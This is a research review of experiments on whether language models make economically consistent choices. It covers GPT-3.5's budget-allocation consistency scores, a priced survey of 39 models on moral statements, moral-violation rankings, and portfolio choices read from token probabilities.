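All five get a CCEI of 1, but switching between them can cause contradictions. Suppose a chooser spends everything on the cheaper good when the rates are 0.60 and 0.50, buying (60, 0), and then splits the points evenly when the rates are 0.80 and 0.20, buying (40, 10). The second bundle would have cost about 87 points in the first round, and the first would have cost 75 in the second, so the CCEI is 0.87. A high score is therefore good evidence that the chooser kept to one way of choosing, but it doesn't show which one.

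### What did GPT-3.5 seem to prefer?

To describe what the model and the people wanted, Chen and colleagues fitted a *CES utility function* to their choices:

> U(a, b) = [α·a^ρ + (1 − α)·b^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α measures how much the first good matters compared with the second. The first good is money today in the time task, money for oneself in the social task and meat in the food task. In the risk task, α applies to whichever payoff is larger. The curvature ρ sets how strongly choices respond to prices. When ρ is 1 and α is 0.5, the chooser spends everything on the cheaper good. When ρ is 0, they spend fixed shares of the budget on each good, and at very negative values they buy the goods in nearly fixed proportions.

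The researchers left out runs and people with a CCEI below 0.95, since a utility function would describe those choices poorly. They pooled the rest and estimated one pair of parameters for each group and domain.

| Domain | α, GPT-3.5 | α, people | ρ, GPT-3.5 | ρ, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Time | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Social | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
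| Food | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

Chen and colleagues read these as differences in taste, and conclude that GPT-3.5 cares more about the stranger than people do, likes meat less and is more patient. The pooled estimates don't support the claim about patience. The difference is not significant, and the estimate of people's α for time is almost meaningless because its standard error is 2.849 on a scale from 0 to 1. Separate estimates for each person do support the claim, with an average α of 0.547 for people and 0.504 for the model's runs.

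In those separate estimates, people also differed from one another much more than GPT-3.5's runs did. The standard deviation of α in the food task was 0.236 among people and 0.005 among GPT-3.5's runs. In the social task, it was 0.203 among people and 0.019 among the runs.

The similarity of the model's estimates across domains is more surprising. Its α stays between 0.501 and 0.512 and its ρ between 0.466 and 0.520, while people's ρ ranges from 0.330 to 0.981. If these estimates reflect preferences, GPT-3.5 valued a stranger's dollar almost as much as its own, a dollar next month almost as much as one today, and a kilogram of tomatoes almost as much as a kilogram of meat. An even weight makes sense in the risk task, where the two assets are equally likely to pay. But there is no obvious reason why attitudes to risk, delay, sharing and food should also have nearly the same curvature.

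### One rule for four pairs of goods

A rule that ignores what the goods are would explain the similarity. Suppose a point buys m units of A or n units of B, and the chooser divides the 100 points in the proportion m to n. The quantities are then:

> a = m × 100m/(m + n) = 100m²/(m + n)
>
> b = n × 100n/(m + n) = 100n²/(m + n)

If a point buys m units of A or n units of B, the quantities chosen, a and b, have the ratio a/b = (m/n)². For example, when a point buys 2 units of A or 1 of B, the chooser puts twice as many points on A. Each of those points also buys twice as much, so the chooser gets 4 units of A for every unit of B.

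For the CES function, Chen and colleagues give the condition for the best bundle as:

> ln(a/b) = [ln(p_A/p_B) + ln((1 − α)/α)] / (ρ − 1)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the second logarithm is zero and the divisor is −0.5, so a/b = (p_B/p_A)². A price is the reciprocal of the units a point buys, so this ratio equals (m/n)². Splitting points in proportion to the exchange rates is therefore equivalent to maximising a CES utility with α and ρ both equal to 0.5.

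The four pairs of estimates are close to those values. The next table shows how large the remaining differences are by converting the estimates into points spent on the first good when a point buys four times as much of it as of the second, and when it buys a quarter as much. In the risk task, the first good is one of the two assets.

| | GPT-3.5, four times as much | GPT-3.5, a quarter as much | People, four times as much | People, a quarter as much |
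|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Risk | 80 | 20 | 81 | 19 |
| Time | 78 | 24 | 100 | 0 |
| Social | 83 | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| Food | 79 | 21 | 80 | 42 |

GPT-3.5 is never more than 4 points from the rule. People's estimates also match the rule in the risk task, but partly by coincidence. When one asset returns twice as much as the other, people's estimates imply putting 75 points on the higher-return asset, while the rule gives 67.

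The model followed the rule only approximately, splitting its points roughly in proportion to the rates. Its ρ for time is about 11 standard errors below the 0.5 that the rule implies, and it had some GARP violations, whereas a perfect rule-follower would have had none. Chen and colleagues print some of the model's answers to their comprehension questions, at rates of 0.80 and 0.20. It split the points 80 and 20 in the social task, as the rule predicts, but 75 and 25 in the time task and 70 and 30 in the food task.

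The individual choices allow a closer check than the averages. Chen and colleagues plot A's share of the total quantity against the logarithm of the price ratio for each run's 25 choices. Under the proportional rule, every choice would lie on the curve 1/(1 + (p_A/p_B)²), while an even split of points would give the flatter curve 1/(1 + p_A/p_B). A researcher could also use the CCEI to score how well the utility function √a + √b alone explains each run, because the index is easy to compute for narrower classes of utility function, as Polisson and Quah point out.

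### The same rule with prices the other way round

If GPT-3.5 was responding to the printed numbers, it should spend more on the more expensive good when the prompt gives prices in points per unit, because that good then has the larger number. The prompt would show 1/m for A and 1/n for B, and a chooser who divided 100 points in that proportion would spend 100n/(m + n) on A and 100m/(m + n) on B. This buys 100mn/(m + n) units of each good, so the quantities are equal at any prices.

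Equal quantities would be unrelated to relative prices, so the demand correlation should be near 0, apart from rounding. The observed averages were −0.053 for risk, −0.116 for time, 0.267 for social and −0.499 for food preferences.

The first two figures are close to the prediction. A chooser who ignored the prices would get a negative figure on average, because a given number of points buys less of an expensive good. An unchanging split of points gives −1, and completely random splits average about −0.4, according to a rough calculation for budgets like these. To get near 0, GPT-3.5 must have moved points towards the more expensive good, as the misapplied rule would.

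The other two figures don't fit the misapplied rule, which would have the model buy equal quantities of both goods. In the social task the model tended to buy more of the expensive good, and in the food task it still bought more of the cheaper one. The printed answers don't fit either. With the goods priced at 1.25 and 5 points per unit, the rule would put 20 points on the first good, but GPT-3.5 put 40 there in the time task, 80 in the food task and all 100 in the social task.

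Nor does the rule by itself explain why consistency fell with this wording, since always buying equal quantities can't cause a contradiction.

Rounding might explain some of that fall. All the allocations that Chen and colleagues print are multiples of 5. Suppose a chooser follows the misapplied rule but rounds to the nearest 10 points, and the prompt gives prices of 1.00 point per unit of A and 5.88 per unit of B. Under the rule, the chooser would spend 14.5 points on A and 85.5 on B. Rounded to 10 and 90, these amounts buy about 10 units of A and 15.3 of B. With the prices swapped, the chooser gets 15.3 of A and 10 of B. Each bundle would have cost about 74 points in the other round, so this pair alone lowers the CCEI to 0.74.

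In the units-per-point wording, the same rounding doesn't lower the score, because it never moves points away from a good that has become relatively cheaper. One rounded rule could therefore score perfectly in one wording and poorly in the other. It would take a simulation to find out whether 25 random rounds contain enough bad pairs to produce averages near 0.90. Rounding is unlikely to explain the result on the social task, where the model did no better than random choosers.

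Chen and colleagues describe the plots for this wording as "disordered" and flatter than the originals. The rule would explain the flatness, since equal quantities would put every choice on a level line at one half. The disorder is harder to explain with any single rule.

### Does it matter if a preference is only a rule?

Many economists would say that the difference doesn't matter. *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (Moscati and Tubaro, 2009) describes the usual argument: people do not consciously maximise a utility function, but their choices can look as if they did. On this view, a chooser who always splits points in proportion to the rates has the utility function √a + √b, because the two descriptions predict the same purchases. Chen and colleagues make a claim of this kind when they write that language models "can act as if they are rational decision makers",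 so finding a simple rule behind the choices would not refute it.

In 1962, the economist Gary Becker showed that demand can fall as prices rise even when shoppers choose at random, so this pattern doesn't by itself prove that they choose rationally. Suppose a point buys 0.80 units of a good and a shopper spends a random number of points on it, from 0 to 100. The shopper buys 40 units on average, or 20 if the price doubles. Demand falls because the budget buys less, even though the shopper has no preferences. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, a summary of Becker's article, Ricottone notes that the argument also covers households that keep buying what they bought before until they can no longer afford it.

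Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational", but Sundstrom (2014) warns that this applies to totals across many households. Peck (2006) shows that the average purchases of Becker's random shoppers are exactly those of a Cobb-Douglas consumer who spends half the budget on each good. If researchers averaged many random choosers' purchases in each round and then scored the averages, the CCEI would approach 1, although each chooser scores about 0.72 on budgets like those in the GPT-3.5 experiment. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each run separately.

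Becker used the result to defend standard economics, arguing that if demand comes out the same whether or not consumers are rational, economists may as well assume they are. In a passage that the blog Fresh Economic Thinking quotes, he accepted that the main evidence for treating households "as if" they were rational equally supports treating them "as if" they were irrational. Critics think this counts against the assumption of rationality. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) calls it strange to keep an assumption because it is superfluous. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* argues that Becker's defence is weak and has had a bad influence on the design of experiments.

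For language models, Becker's argument weakens the demand correlation as evidence of preferences, since the correlation can be negative without them. The argument weakens GARP results less, because nearly all individual random choosers fail GARP. Fixed rules are a bigger problem for GARP than random choice is.

The "as if" reply also has a limit. A utility function is useful because it predicts choices in untested situations. If GPT-3.5 had behaved as if it maximised √a + √b over dollars or kilograms, it would have bought about the same bundles when the prompt stated the same prices in points per unit. It did not, so the utility function describes its choices in only one of the two formats. A rule about printed numbers at least predicts that the wording will matter, though this particular rule gets only some of the results right.

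### What does a score below 1 measure?

Economists disagree about what scores of 0.70 or 0.90 mean. In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) found at least 70 empirical papers that use the CCEI and argued that many of them misread it.

Echenique first disputes the idea that a score of 0.8 means the chooser wasted 20% of their income. In his example, scaled to a budget of 100, a consumer buys (40, 80) at prices (0.5, 1) and (100, 0) at prices (1, 0.5). The first bundle would have cost 80 at the second prices, and the second would have cost 50 at the first prices, so the CCEI is 0.8. But if the consumer had swapped the two purchases, the same goods would have cost 130 instead of 200, a saving of 35%. Echenique also asks what the 20% is a waste of. It can't be utility in the ordinary sense, since no utility function fits the choices.

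He also shows that the CCEI can miss large differences in how stable someone's preferences are. For example, two people might each have a "Dr Jekyll" and a "Mr Hyde" side with opposite tastes. Alice lets Hyde choose in nine rounds out of ten, while Bob alternates between the two. Prices also alternate between two settings. Both people get a CCEI of 0.8, because the index depends on the worst contradiction and each of them has the same one. The Houtman-Maks index, which is the largest share of rounds free of contradictions, would be 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob.

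In another of his examples, the less stable chooser even scores higher. Four goods have prices (2, 3, 1, 1) in odd rounds and (1, 1, 2, 3) in even rounds. One chooser splits the budget equally between the first two goods in odd rounds and the last two in even rounds, and scores about 0.42. Another spends everything on the first good in odd rounds and on the third in even rounds, and scores 0.50. Echenique measures instability by the distance between a chooser's odd-round and even-round spending shares, which is about 41% larger for the second chooser.

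Even if 99.9% of random choosers fail a test, the test may not catch a model that alternates between two particular sets of tastes. Suppose there are three goods, and the model sometimes chooses as Hyde, who spends 98% of the budget on the second good, and sometimes as Jekyll, who spends 98% on the third. If Hyde faces prices (1, 1, 0.1) and Jekyll faces (1, 0.1, 1), their choices contradict each other and the CCEI is about 0.2. If Jekyll faces (0.1, 1, 1) instead, there is no contradiction. Random choosers do equally well on both pairs of budgets, because the pairs differ only in how the goods are labelled, so a random-choice benchmark can't show which pair would catch the model.

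Polisson and Quah disagree that the index is hard to interpret, and describe it as cost efficiency in the worst round. Echenique accepts this description and recommends it over talk of wasted income. It is still disputed whether a higher score means a more rational chooser. Echenique advises reporting several indices together, which Chen and colleagues did.

These criticisms hardly affect GPT-3.5's scores of 0.997 to 0.999, because most of those runs contained no contradictions to measure. They matter more for comparisons between imperfect scores. When prices were stated in points per unit, the model averaged 0.901 for risk and 0.884 for time, but a gap that small is weak evidence of which set of choices was more erratic.

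### When does a score of 1 guarantee GARP?

An exact tie in cost can leave the CCEI at 1 even though the choices violate GARP. Andrews gives a short proof that random prices rule out such ties. A bundle chosen in one round costs exactly the budget in another only if the other round's prices satisfy one equation, which with two goods is a line on the plane of possible prices. A random point from a continuous distribution has zero chance of landing on a line chosen without reference to it. With 25 rounds there are only 600 such comparisons, so the chance of any tie is still zero. Without ties, every rejected bundle in a contradictory cycle costs less than the budget. Cutting the budgets by a small enough amount therefore leaves the whole cycle in place, so the CCEI is below 1.

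The GPT-3.5 experiment does not meet the conditions of the proof, which requires prices from a continuous range and choices that depend only on their own round. Exchange rates had two decimals, the model tended to answer in round numbers, and it probably saw all 25 rounds in one prompt. This makes ties possible, where a bundle chosen in one round would use exactly the full budget in another. Suppose the rates are 0.80 and 0.40 in one round and the model puts 70 of its 100 points on A, which buys (56, 12). In another round the rates are 1.00 and 0.30 and it splits the points evenly, which buys (50, 15). Buying (50, 15) in the first round would take exactly 100 points, and buying (56, 12) in the second would take 96. These choices violate GARP, but their CCEI is 1.

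Chen and colleagues treat a CCEI of 1 as equivalent to having no GARP violations, so their pass rates could include a few runs that score 1 but violate GARP. Such runs should be rare, and researchers can avoid miscounting them by checking for GARP violations directly.

Andrews points out that GARP captures everything utility maximisation implies for a given set of choices, so once a model has passed, no further test of the same choices can show that it wasn't maximising some utility function. Many utility functions will fit those choices, and α and ρ describe only the best fit within the CES family. Researchers would need new choices to find out whether GPT-3.5 was following a rule.

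### Experiments that could separate them

Adding rounds or goods would not reveal that a model is following the proportional rule, because the rule's choices match a CES utility with ρ = 0.5 for any number of goods. A stricter test of choices under uncertainty, which Andrews takes from Echenique and Saito, is whether one set of beliefs and one utility function for money can explain all the choices. The rule would pass this test too, because its choices match those of a person who thinks both assets are equally likely to pay and whose utility is the square root of the money received.

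A better experiment would change something that affects choices made by a rule but not choices based on a preference, or the reverse. The table shows how many points three choosers would put on the first good when a point buys 0.80 units of it or 0.20 of the second. One always splits its points evenly, one divides them in proportion to the printed numbers, and one prefers the amounts of the two goods, a and b, that maximise √a + √b.

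| Task | Even split | Proportional to printed numbers | Preference for √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Prices in points per unit | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Tomatoes in grams, meat still in kilograms | 50 | 0.4 | 80 |
| Chooser already owns 50 kg of tomatoes | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Asset A pays with 90% probability | 50 | 80 | 99.7 |

Changing the unit of one good may be the simplest test. If a point buys 0.80 kilograms of meat or 0.20 kilograms of tomatoes, writing the tomatoes as 200 grams doesn't change the real options, but a model that follows the printed numbers would put nearly everything on tomatoes. Andrews suggests a similar test for wording, in which researchers write the formal problem first, describe it in several ways, and count contradictory answers across the descriptions as violations.

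An even split would persist under any change of unit or wording, so to detect it researchers have to change what the chooser has reason to want. Someone with a genuine Cobb-Douglas preference would put 90 points on an asset that pays with 90% probability, and would stop buying tomatoes at these prices if they already owned 50 kilograms. A chooser who still puts 50 points on each good is dividing the budget without weighing the goods.

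People sometimes use such rules too, so researchers should test a human sample with the same changes. The comparison would also show how much people's choices normally shift when the odds or their existing possessions change, which we can't learn from the square-root example.

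## Are models consistent when they trade off moral positions?

In the only budget-style experiment on moral questions, most models were about as consistent as random choosers. Seror (2024) tested 39 models in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, and the highest consistency score (CCEI) was 0.417. Seven models were more consistent than at least 95% of random choosers given the same options, which is more models than chance would normally produce. But this test was much harder than the two-good tasks in which large models score almost 1, so the lower scores don't show that models are less consistent about morality than about money.

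### A price on agreement

In an ordinary survey, people can agree with every statement as strongly as they like, so their answers involve no trade-offs. Seror's *priced survey* asks the same questions many times, and in each round a constraint makes agreeing with one statement cost agreement with others. The models rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). According to the statements, it is morally acceptable to:

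1. withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm
2. let machines make morally significant decisions on their own if they are more efficient
3. use personal data without consent if society benefits significantly
4. accept some risk of harm to a few people to save many lives
5. restrict individual autonomy to improve society's overall welfare

A complete answer is a list of five ratings, which takes the place of a bundle. Writing q₁ to q₅ for the ratings, one of the constraints is:

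> 2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12

The answers (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) and (3, 2, 2, 2, 0) both satisfy the constraint. Raising agreement with the first statement by one point requires lowering total agreement with the others by two.

Shoppers generally want more of every good, but people answering a survey don't want to agree as much as possible. They have an ideal answer somewhere on the scale, and a constraint that always limits agreement would approach it from only one side. Seror therefore changes the corner from which the constraint measures answers. A corner is an answer made up entirely of 0s and 5s, such as (5, 0, 5, 5, 5). Measured from there, the same prices give:

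> 2(5 − q₁) + q₂ + (5 − q₃) + (5 − q₄) + (5 − q₅) = 12

In effect, the model starts at that corner and has 12 points to spend on moving away from it. It now spends points to raise its agreement with the second statement and to lower its agreement with the other four. The answer (3, 2, 3, 3, 3) uses exactly 12 points.

The method requires a budget that is always too small for the model to reach its ideal answer. Seror therefore first asked each model for its ratings without any constraint. If 12 points would have been enough to reach those ratings from a given starting corner, the round started from the opposite corner.

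Contradictions then work as they do with goods. Suppose a model starts from (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) in two rounds. It answers (5, 0, 2, 0, 0) when the first statement has the double price and (0, 5, 2, 0, 0) when the second does. Each answer costs 12 points in the round where the model gave it but would have cost 7 in the other, so the CCEI is 7/12, or 0.58.

The space of possible answers to five statements has 32 corners. Seror combined each corner with five sets of prices, each doubling the price of a different statement. This made 160 constrained rounds, in addition to the unconstrained one. The models completed these rounds between 20 and 25 October 2024.

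### Why compare the models with random choices?

In each prompt, Seror listed 100 randomly drawn answers that met the constraint and asked for the number of the one that best fitted the model's preferences. Models often make arithmetic mistakes, so Seror didn't ask them to construct the answers themselves.

A strict GARP test is unfair here because the lists omit most of the possible answers. Each constraint allows 521 answers, so a model's favourite appears on the list only about one time in five. Even a model with perfectly steady preferences could therefore contradict itself, as it could with the shorter menus given to GPT-3.5.

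Seror therefore adapted a statistical test by the economist Laurens Cherchye and colleagues. For each model, a program generated 1,000 datasets by picking at random from the same lists the model had seen. A model passes at the 5% level if no more than 50 of those datasets have a CCEI at least as high as the model's.

The test also detects models that always give the same answer, a pattern that would get a perfect score in the two-good tasks. Several models answered "Option 1" in every constrained round, which amounts to choosing at random because the options were in random order.

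### Which models passed?

| Significance level | Models that passed | Expected by chance among 39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 7 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 4 |

If all 39 models had chosen at random and independently, the chance of seven or more passing at the 5% level would be about 0.3%, so at least some of them were probably more consistent than random choosers. It is much harder to tell which ones, because two of the seven passes could easily be luck, and no model would pass after the correction for multiple comparisons that Wang and colleagues used in their experiment on roles.

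The table lists the seven models that passed at the 5% level, followed by some that failed.

| Model | CCEI | Random datasets scoring at least as high | Constrained rounds answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental, August 2024) | 0.417 | 0.6% | 133 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.400 | 0.8% | 138 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 0.400 | 2.0% | 160 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.389 | 3.5% | 160 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 0.385 | 4.1% | 160 |
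| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.333 | 4.5% | 149 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, from Mistral | 0.385 | 4.9% | 160 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 | 30.1% | 160 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.267 | 64.1% | 160 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.231 | 88.3% | 160 |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 0.176 | 99.1% | 160 |

Size doesn't explain which models passed. Llama 3.2 1B, with about 1 billion parameters, passed, while a 90-billion-parameter model from the same family did worse than 99% of the random datasets. GPT-4o failed, although it averaged 1.000 when Wang and colleagues gave it the two-good risk task.

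Llama 3.2 1B may have passed partly because its free answer was 0 for all five statements. With that answer, the rule about opposite corners would have changed 60 of its 160 rounds, each to a combination of corner and prices already in the set. Its random datasets therefore came from a different set of constraints, which could be why a CCEI of 0.333 was enough for it to pass but not for GPT-4o.

Some models appear in the results twice, and their two scores differ widely. The published results have 37 entries instead of 39, and one is a second copy of Mixtral 8x22B from another provider. It scored 0.316, and 47.8% of random datasets did at least as well, compared with 4.9% for the copy that passed. OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo-preview, which was then another name for gpt-4-0125-preview, failed, with 16.2% of random datasets matching or beating it. A pass in this experiment is therefore weak evidence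 about any particular model.

The CCEI values are also puzzling. All the ratings and prices are whole numbers and every option should cost 12 points, so the index should always be a multiple of 1/12, such as 0.333 or 0.417, but 27 of the 37 published values are not. The calculation may have matched some answers with the wrong prices or corners. If the random datasets went through the same calculation, such a mistake would not create extra false passes, but it would make real consistency harder to detect. Seror has published the data and code, so other researchers could check.

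### Did the models have neutral ideals?

For the seven models that passed at the 5% level, Seror estimated a utility function that falls as answers move away from an ideal:

> u(q) = −½ [a₁(q₁ − b₁)² + … + a₅(q₅ − b₅)²]

Here b₁ to b₅ are the model's ideal ratings, and a₁ to a₅ are the weights it gives the statements. The estimated ideals all lay between 2.20 and 3.06, close to the neutral 2.5. The weights, which add up to 1, lay between 0.14 and 0.25, so the statements seemed to matter about equally. The model gpt-4-0125-preview leaned furthest towards agreement, with 3.05 for withholding the truth and 3.06 for risking harm to a few. Seror calls this "a somewhat more utilitarian moral perspective".

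Random choices would give almost the same estimates. The 32 corners are arranged evenly around the middle of the scale, so random choices from all of them average about 2.5 for every statement, with equal weights, although switching to opposite corners can shift this a little. The near-neutral ideals therefore don't show that the models held neutral views.

The low scores are even evidence against the model having neutral views. If Seror's calculation is right, a CCEI of 0.417 means that the model's worst contradiction involved answers at most 5 points in total from another round's corner, so their ratings were on average no more than 1 point from a 0 or a 5. A model with neutral views had no reason to choose such answers, because a typical list included about 16 answers with every rating between 1 and 4, out of the 86 such answers among the 521 valid ones in each round.

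Seror treats these estimates as preliminary, because no utility function can fully explain choices that violate GARP. When answering freely, most models gave ratings below their estimated ideals for using personal data, restricting autonomy and letting machines decide, which Seror interprets as under-reporting their agreement. But if the estimates come out near 2.5 whatever a model prefers, any model that disagrees when asked directly will seem to under-report. For example, Llama 3.2 1B answered 0 to everything, yet its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8.

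### How similar were the seven models?

To compare the models without assuming a utility function, Seror used a method from Seror (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Approach to Heterogeneity Analysis*, which is designed for data on consumers. It has four steps:

1. Draw 20 rounds from each of the seven models, making a synthetic dataset of 140 choices.
2. Find the largest group of models whose choices can be combined without a contradiction, after scaling every budget down to 0.333 of its size.
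3. Set that group aside and repeat the search until every model belongs to a group.
4. Build 500 such datasets and count how often each pair of models ends up in the same group.

Pairs of models shared a group in 24% to 48% of the datasets. Claude 3 Sonnet, the experimental Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen1.5-110B were the most similar, and each pair of them shared a group 48% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B was the least similar to the others. Seror concludes that the models share a core of moral reasoning, probably because they learned from similar text.

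This conclusion depends on how often random choosers would share a group. Seror doesn't report that rate, so we can't tell whether 48% is high or 24% is low. The rate might be quite high, because the method ignores every comparison in which the rejected answer cost more than a third of the budget. Seror chose this lenient level because it was the lowest CCEI among the seven models.

Models in the same group also don't necessarily give similar answers. Seror points out that two models can choose quite differently without contradicting each other. A pair might have had few chances to conflict in the 20 rounds drawn from each.

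Seror also writes that the models "all belong to the same type in approximately a quarter" of the datasets. The pairwise figures don't establish this, because every pair among three models could share a type in a quarter of the datasets without all three sharing one in any dataset.

### Why were the scores so low?

The scores are low partly because the test is long. Its 160 rounds contain 12,720 pairs of choices that could conflict, compared with 300 in a standard run. Random choosers typically scored about 0.3 on this test, judging by how the models ranked against them, and about 0.72 on the two-good budgets. A score of 0.4 is therefore less bad than it looks, but still much closer to random choice than to perfect consistency.

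Seror regards the scores as a lower bound on the models' consistency, because the lists often left out the answer a model would have preferred. The size of this effect is unknown, but researchers could estimate it by simulating a chooser with a fixed utility function on the same lists and computing its CCEI. If this chooser scored 0.9, the lists would explain little of the models' shortfall.

The format probably also made the models less consistent. Each prompt contained 500 ratings and instructed the model to reply with an option number and no explanation. GPT-3.5 became less consistent even when choosing from a menu of only 11 bundles. Some models may not have compared the options. One Mistral model chose Option 11 and added that this was "just a random selection" because it had no personal preferences.

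Always choosing Option 1 is an extreme case of a common bias. All but one of the open-weight models tested in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* favoured the first option on a menu to some degree. When lists are shuffled, even a partial bias makes some of the choices in a run random.

Refusals are a less likely cause. If a model gave no usable answer, Seror repeated the request up to twice, then left the round blank. Leaving out rounds can only remove contradictions, and the two models with the highest scores had 27 and 22 missing rounds. But the random datasets left out the same rounds, so the comparison is still fair unless a model refused mainly when it had no clear preference.

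The models may also have had no firm preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the option of answering that two values mattered equally or that it depended. When asked directly which value they preferred, the models chose one of these answers in 48% to 100% of cases. Seror's prompt had no such option, so an undecided model had to refuse or pick an answer.

This experiment can't show whether moral questions are harder for models to answer consistently than questions about money or food, because it changed the subject, the number of dimensions, the number of rounds and the format all at once. A fair comparison would keep the 160 lists and replace the five statements with five foods.

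### Tests on people

Nobody seems to have given people the five-statement version. Seror has run shorter priced surveys on people, with two statements each.

*The Priced Survey Methodology* (Seror, 2023) asked 100 online participants about self-interest and helping others, in one free round and eight constrained ones. Their average CCEI was 0.92, and about 60% had no GARP violations. But random choices violated GARP only 54% of the time, partly because budgets that start from different corners cross less often. The test was therefore much easier to pass than the one the models took.

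The second survey, in Seror (2024), *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, asked 469 people in France whether policies should support disadvantaged groups and groups that contribute to the economy. In each of 19 constrained rounds, they answered with sliders that could reach any point on the budget line, so they weren't limited to a list that might omit their favourite answer. On average, one ideal answer could explain 82% of a person's rounds. None of the random datasets was fully consistent. The 82% is a Houtman-Maks score, so it can't be compared with the models' CCEIs.

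The change of index matters for the earlier experiment on models because the CCEI shrinks every budget towards the same starting point. In a July 2026 revision, Seror explains that no single point suits budgets measured from several corners. Seror had originally also argued that answers satisfy GARP exactly when a single-peaked utility function explains them. The revision makes a weaker claim, that answers explained by such a function pass a related test, but passing doesn't guarantee that such a function exists.

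### Moral rankings in newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the priced survey on models from 2025 or 2026 either. The closest experiment is in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4. The models read descriptions of two moral violations, such as a betrayal of loyalty and a physical harm, and chose the worse one. The experiment used seven kinds of violation and no prices, so it tested whether the choices formed a ranking without cycles.

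Each model judged six sets of violations, sorted by severity, in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of choices in all. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output. In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking. Answers chosen by coin flip would do so only about 0.2% of the time, since seven violations can be ranked in 5,040 ways, while their 21 pairs can be answered in over 2 million ways.

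These models' choices were therefore far from random, but few models had firm rankings. Only 8 of the 60 sets fitted a ranking when every choice needed a probability of at least 90%, and six of those were from GPT-5.2.

Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok's ranking almost completely reversed, and physical harm fell from the most serious violation to the second least serious. A preference for whichever option comes first could cause such a reversal. If the prompts always listed the seven kinds of violation in the same order, this preference could also produce a ranking without any moral judgment.

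When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a complete ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. Most people in an earlier study also ranked physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least serious. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set.

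## Are models consistent when they choose among portfolios and products?

Language models choose fairly consistently among portfolios and products when one option is clearly better. When two options are close, their order often decides the choice. The value a model states for a flight on its own may also differ from the value it implies when comparing that flight with another. The main evidence comes from three experiments on 12, 6 and 17 models. None of the experiments used budget lines, so they give no CCEI, but their questions are closer to decisions people might hand over to a model.

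### Reading a preference from one token

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose an annual financial portfolio. Each question described two portfolios by their expected return and their standard deviation, which measures how widely the actual return may vary. One portfolio might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% and 20%. The model had to answer with only the letter A or B.

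Language models write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Before writing a token, the model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token it could write next. A formula called the *softmax* turns these scores into probabilities:

> P(A) = exp(u_A/τ) ÷ [the sum of exp(u_j/τ) over all tokens j]

Here u_A is the logit of the token A, and τ is the temperature. If A has a logit of 3 and B has a logit of 2 at temperature 1, the model is about 2.7 times as likely to answer A as B.

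The economist Daniel McFadden used the same formula in the 1970s to describe people's choices. In his model, each option has a fixed utility plus a random disturbance, and the person takes the option with the highest total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, the probability of each choice is the softmax of the utilities. In a language model, the logits take the place of the utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the disturbances. Researchers have to estimate a person's utilities from many choices, but they can read an open model's logits after a single question.

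This match holds for any model that uses the softmax, even one with no sensible preferences, because any set of logits can serve as a set of utilities. It becomes testable only when the same portfolios appear in several questions. If the logits reflect a stable preference, the gap between two portfolios' logits should depend on their returns and risks, not on their letters or the other options listed.

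Seven of the twelve models were open-weight, so anyone can download them and inspect their logits. The other five came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Buchanan and Foster repeated each question 20 to 50 times for most of these five and counted the answers. The questions drew on 170 portfolios, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%.

Many models lean towards one position, so the researchers asked each question twice, with the portfolios swapped, and took half the difference between the two logit gaps. Suppose a model favours the better portfolio by 2 and whichever portfolio is labelled A by 1. If the better portfolio comes first, the gap between A and B is 2 + 1 = 3. After the swap it is −2 + 1 = −1. Half the difference is 2, the model's preference for the better portfolio. Most of the scores below use this correction, so they describe a model's average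 over both orders, while the answer to a question asked only once still includes any lean towards one position.

### Six tests of the answers

The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on six properties that economists expect of a stable preference.

| Property | What the test does | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | adds up the probability of the listed letters | the model never answers with anything else |
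| Monotonicity | offers one portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the other | the better portfolio always gets the higher probability |
| Transitivity | compares three portfolios in pairs | no cycles |
| Continuity | improves one portfolio in steps while the other stays the same | the preference switches somewhere along the way |
| Reflexivity | lists the same portfolio as both A and B | each letter gets half the probability |
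| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | adds a third portfolio that is worse than both others | the odds between the first two stay the same |

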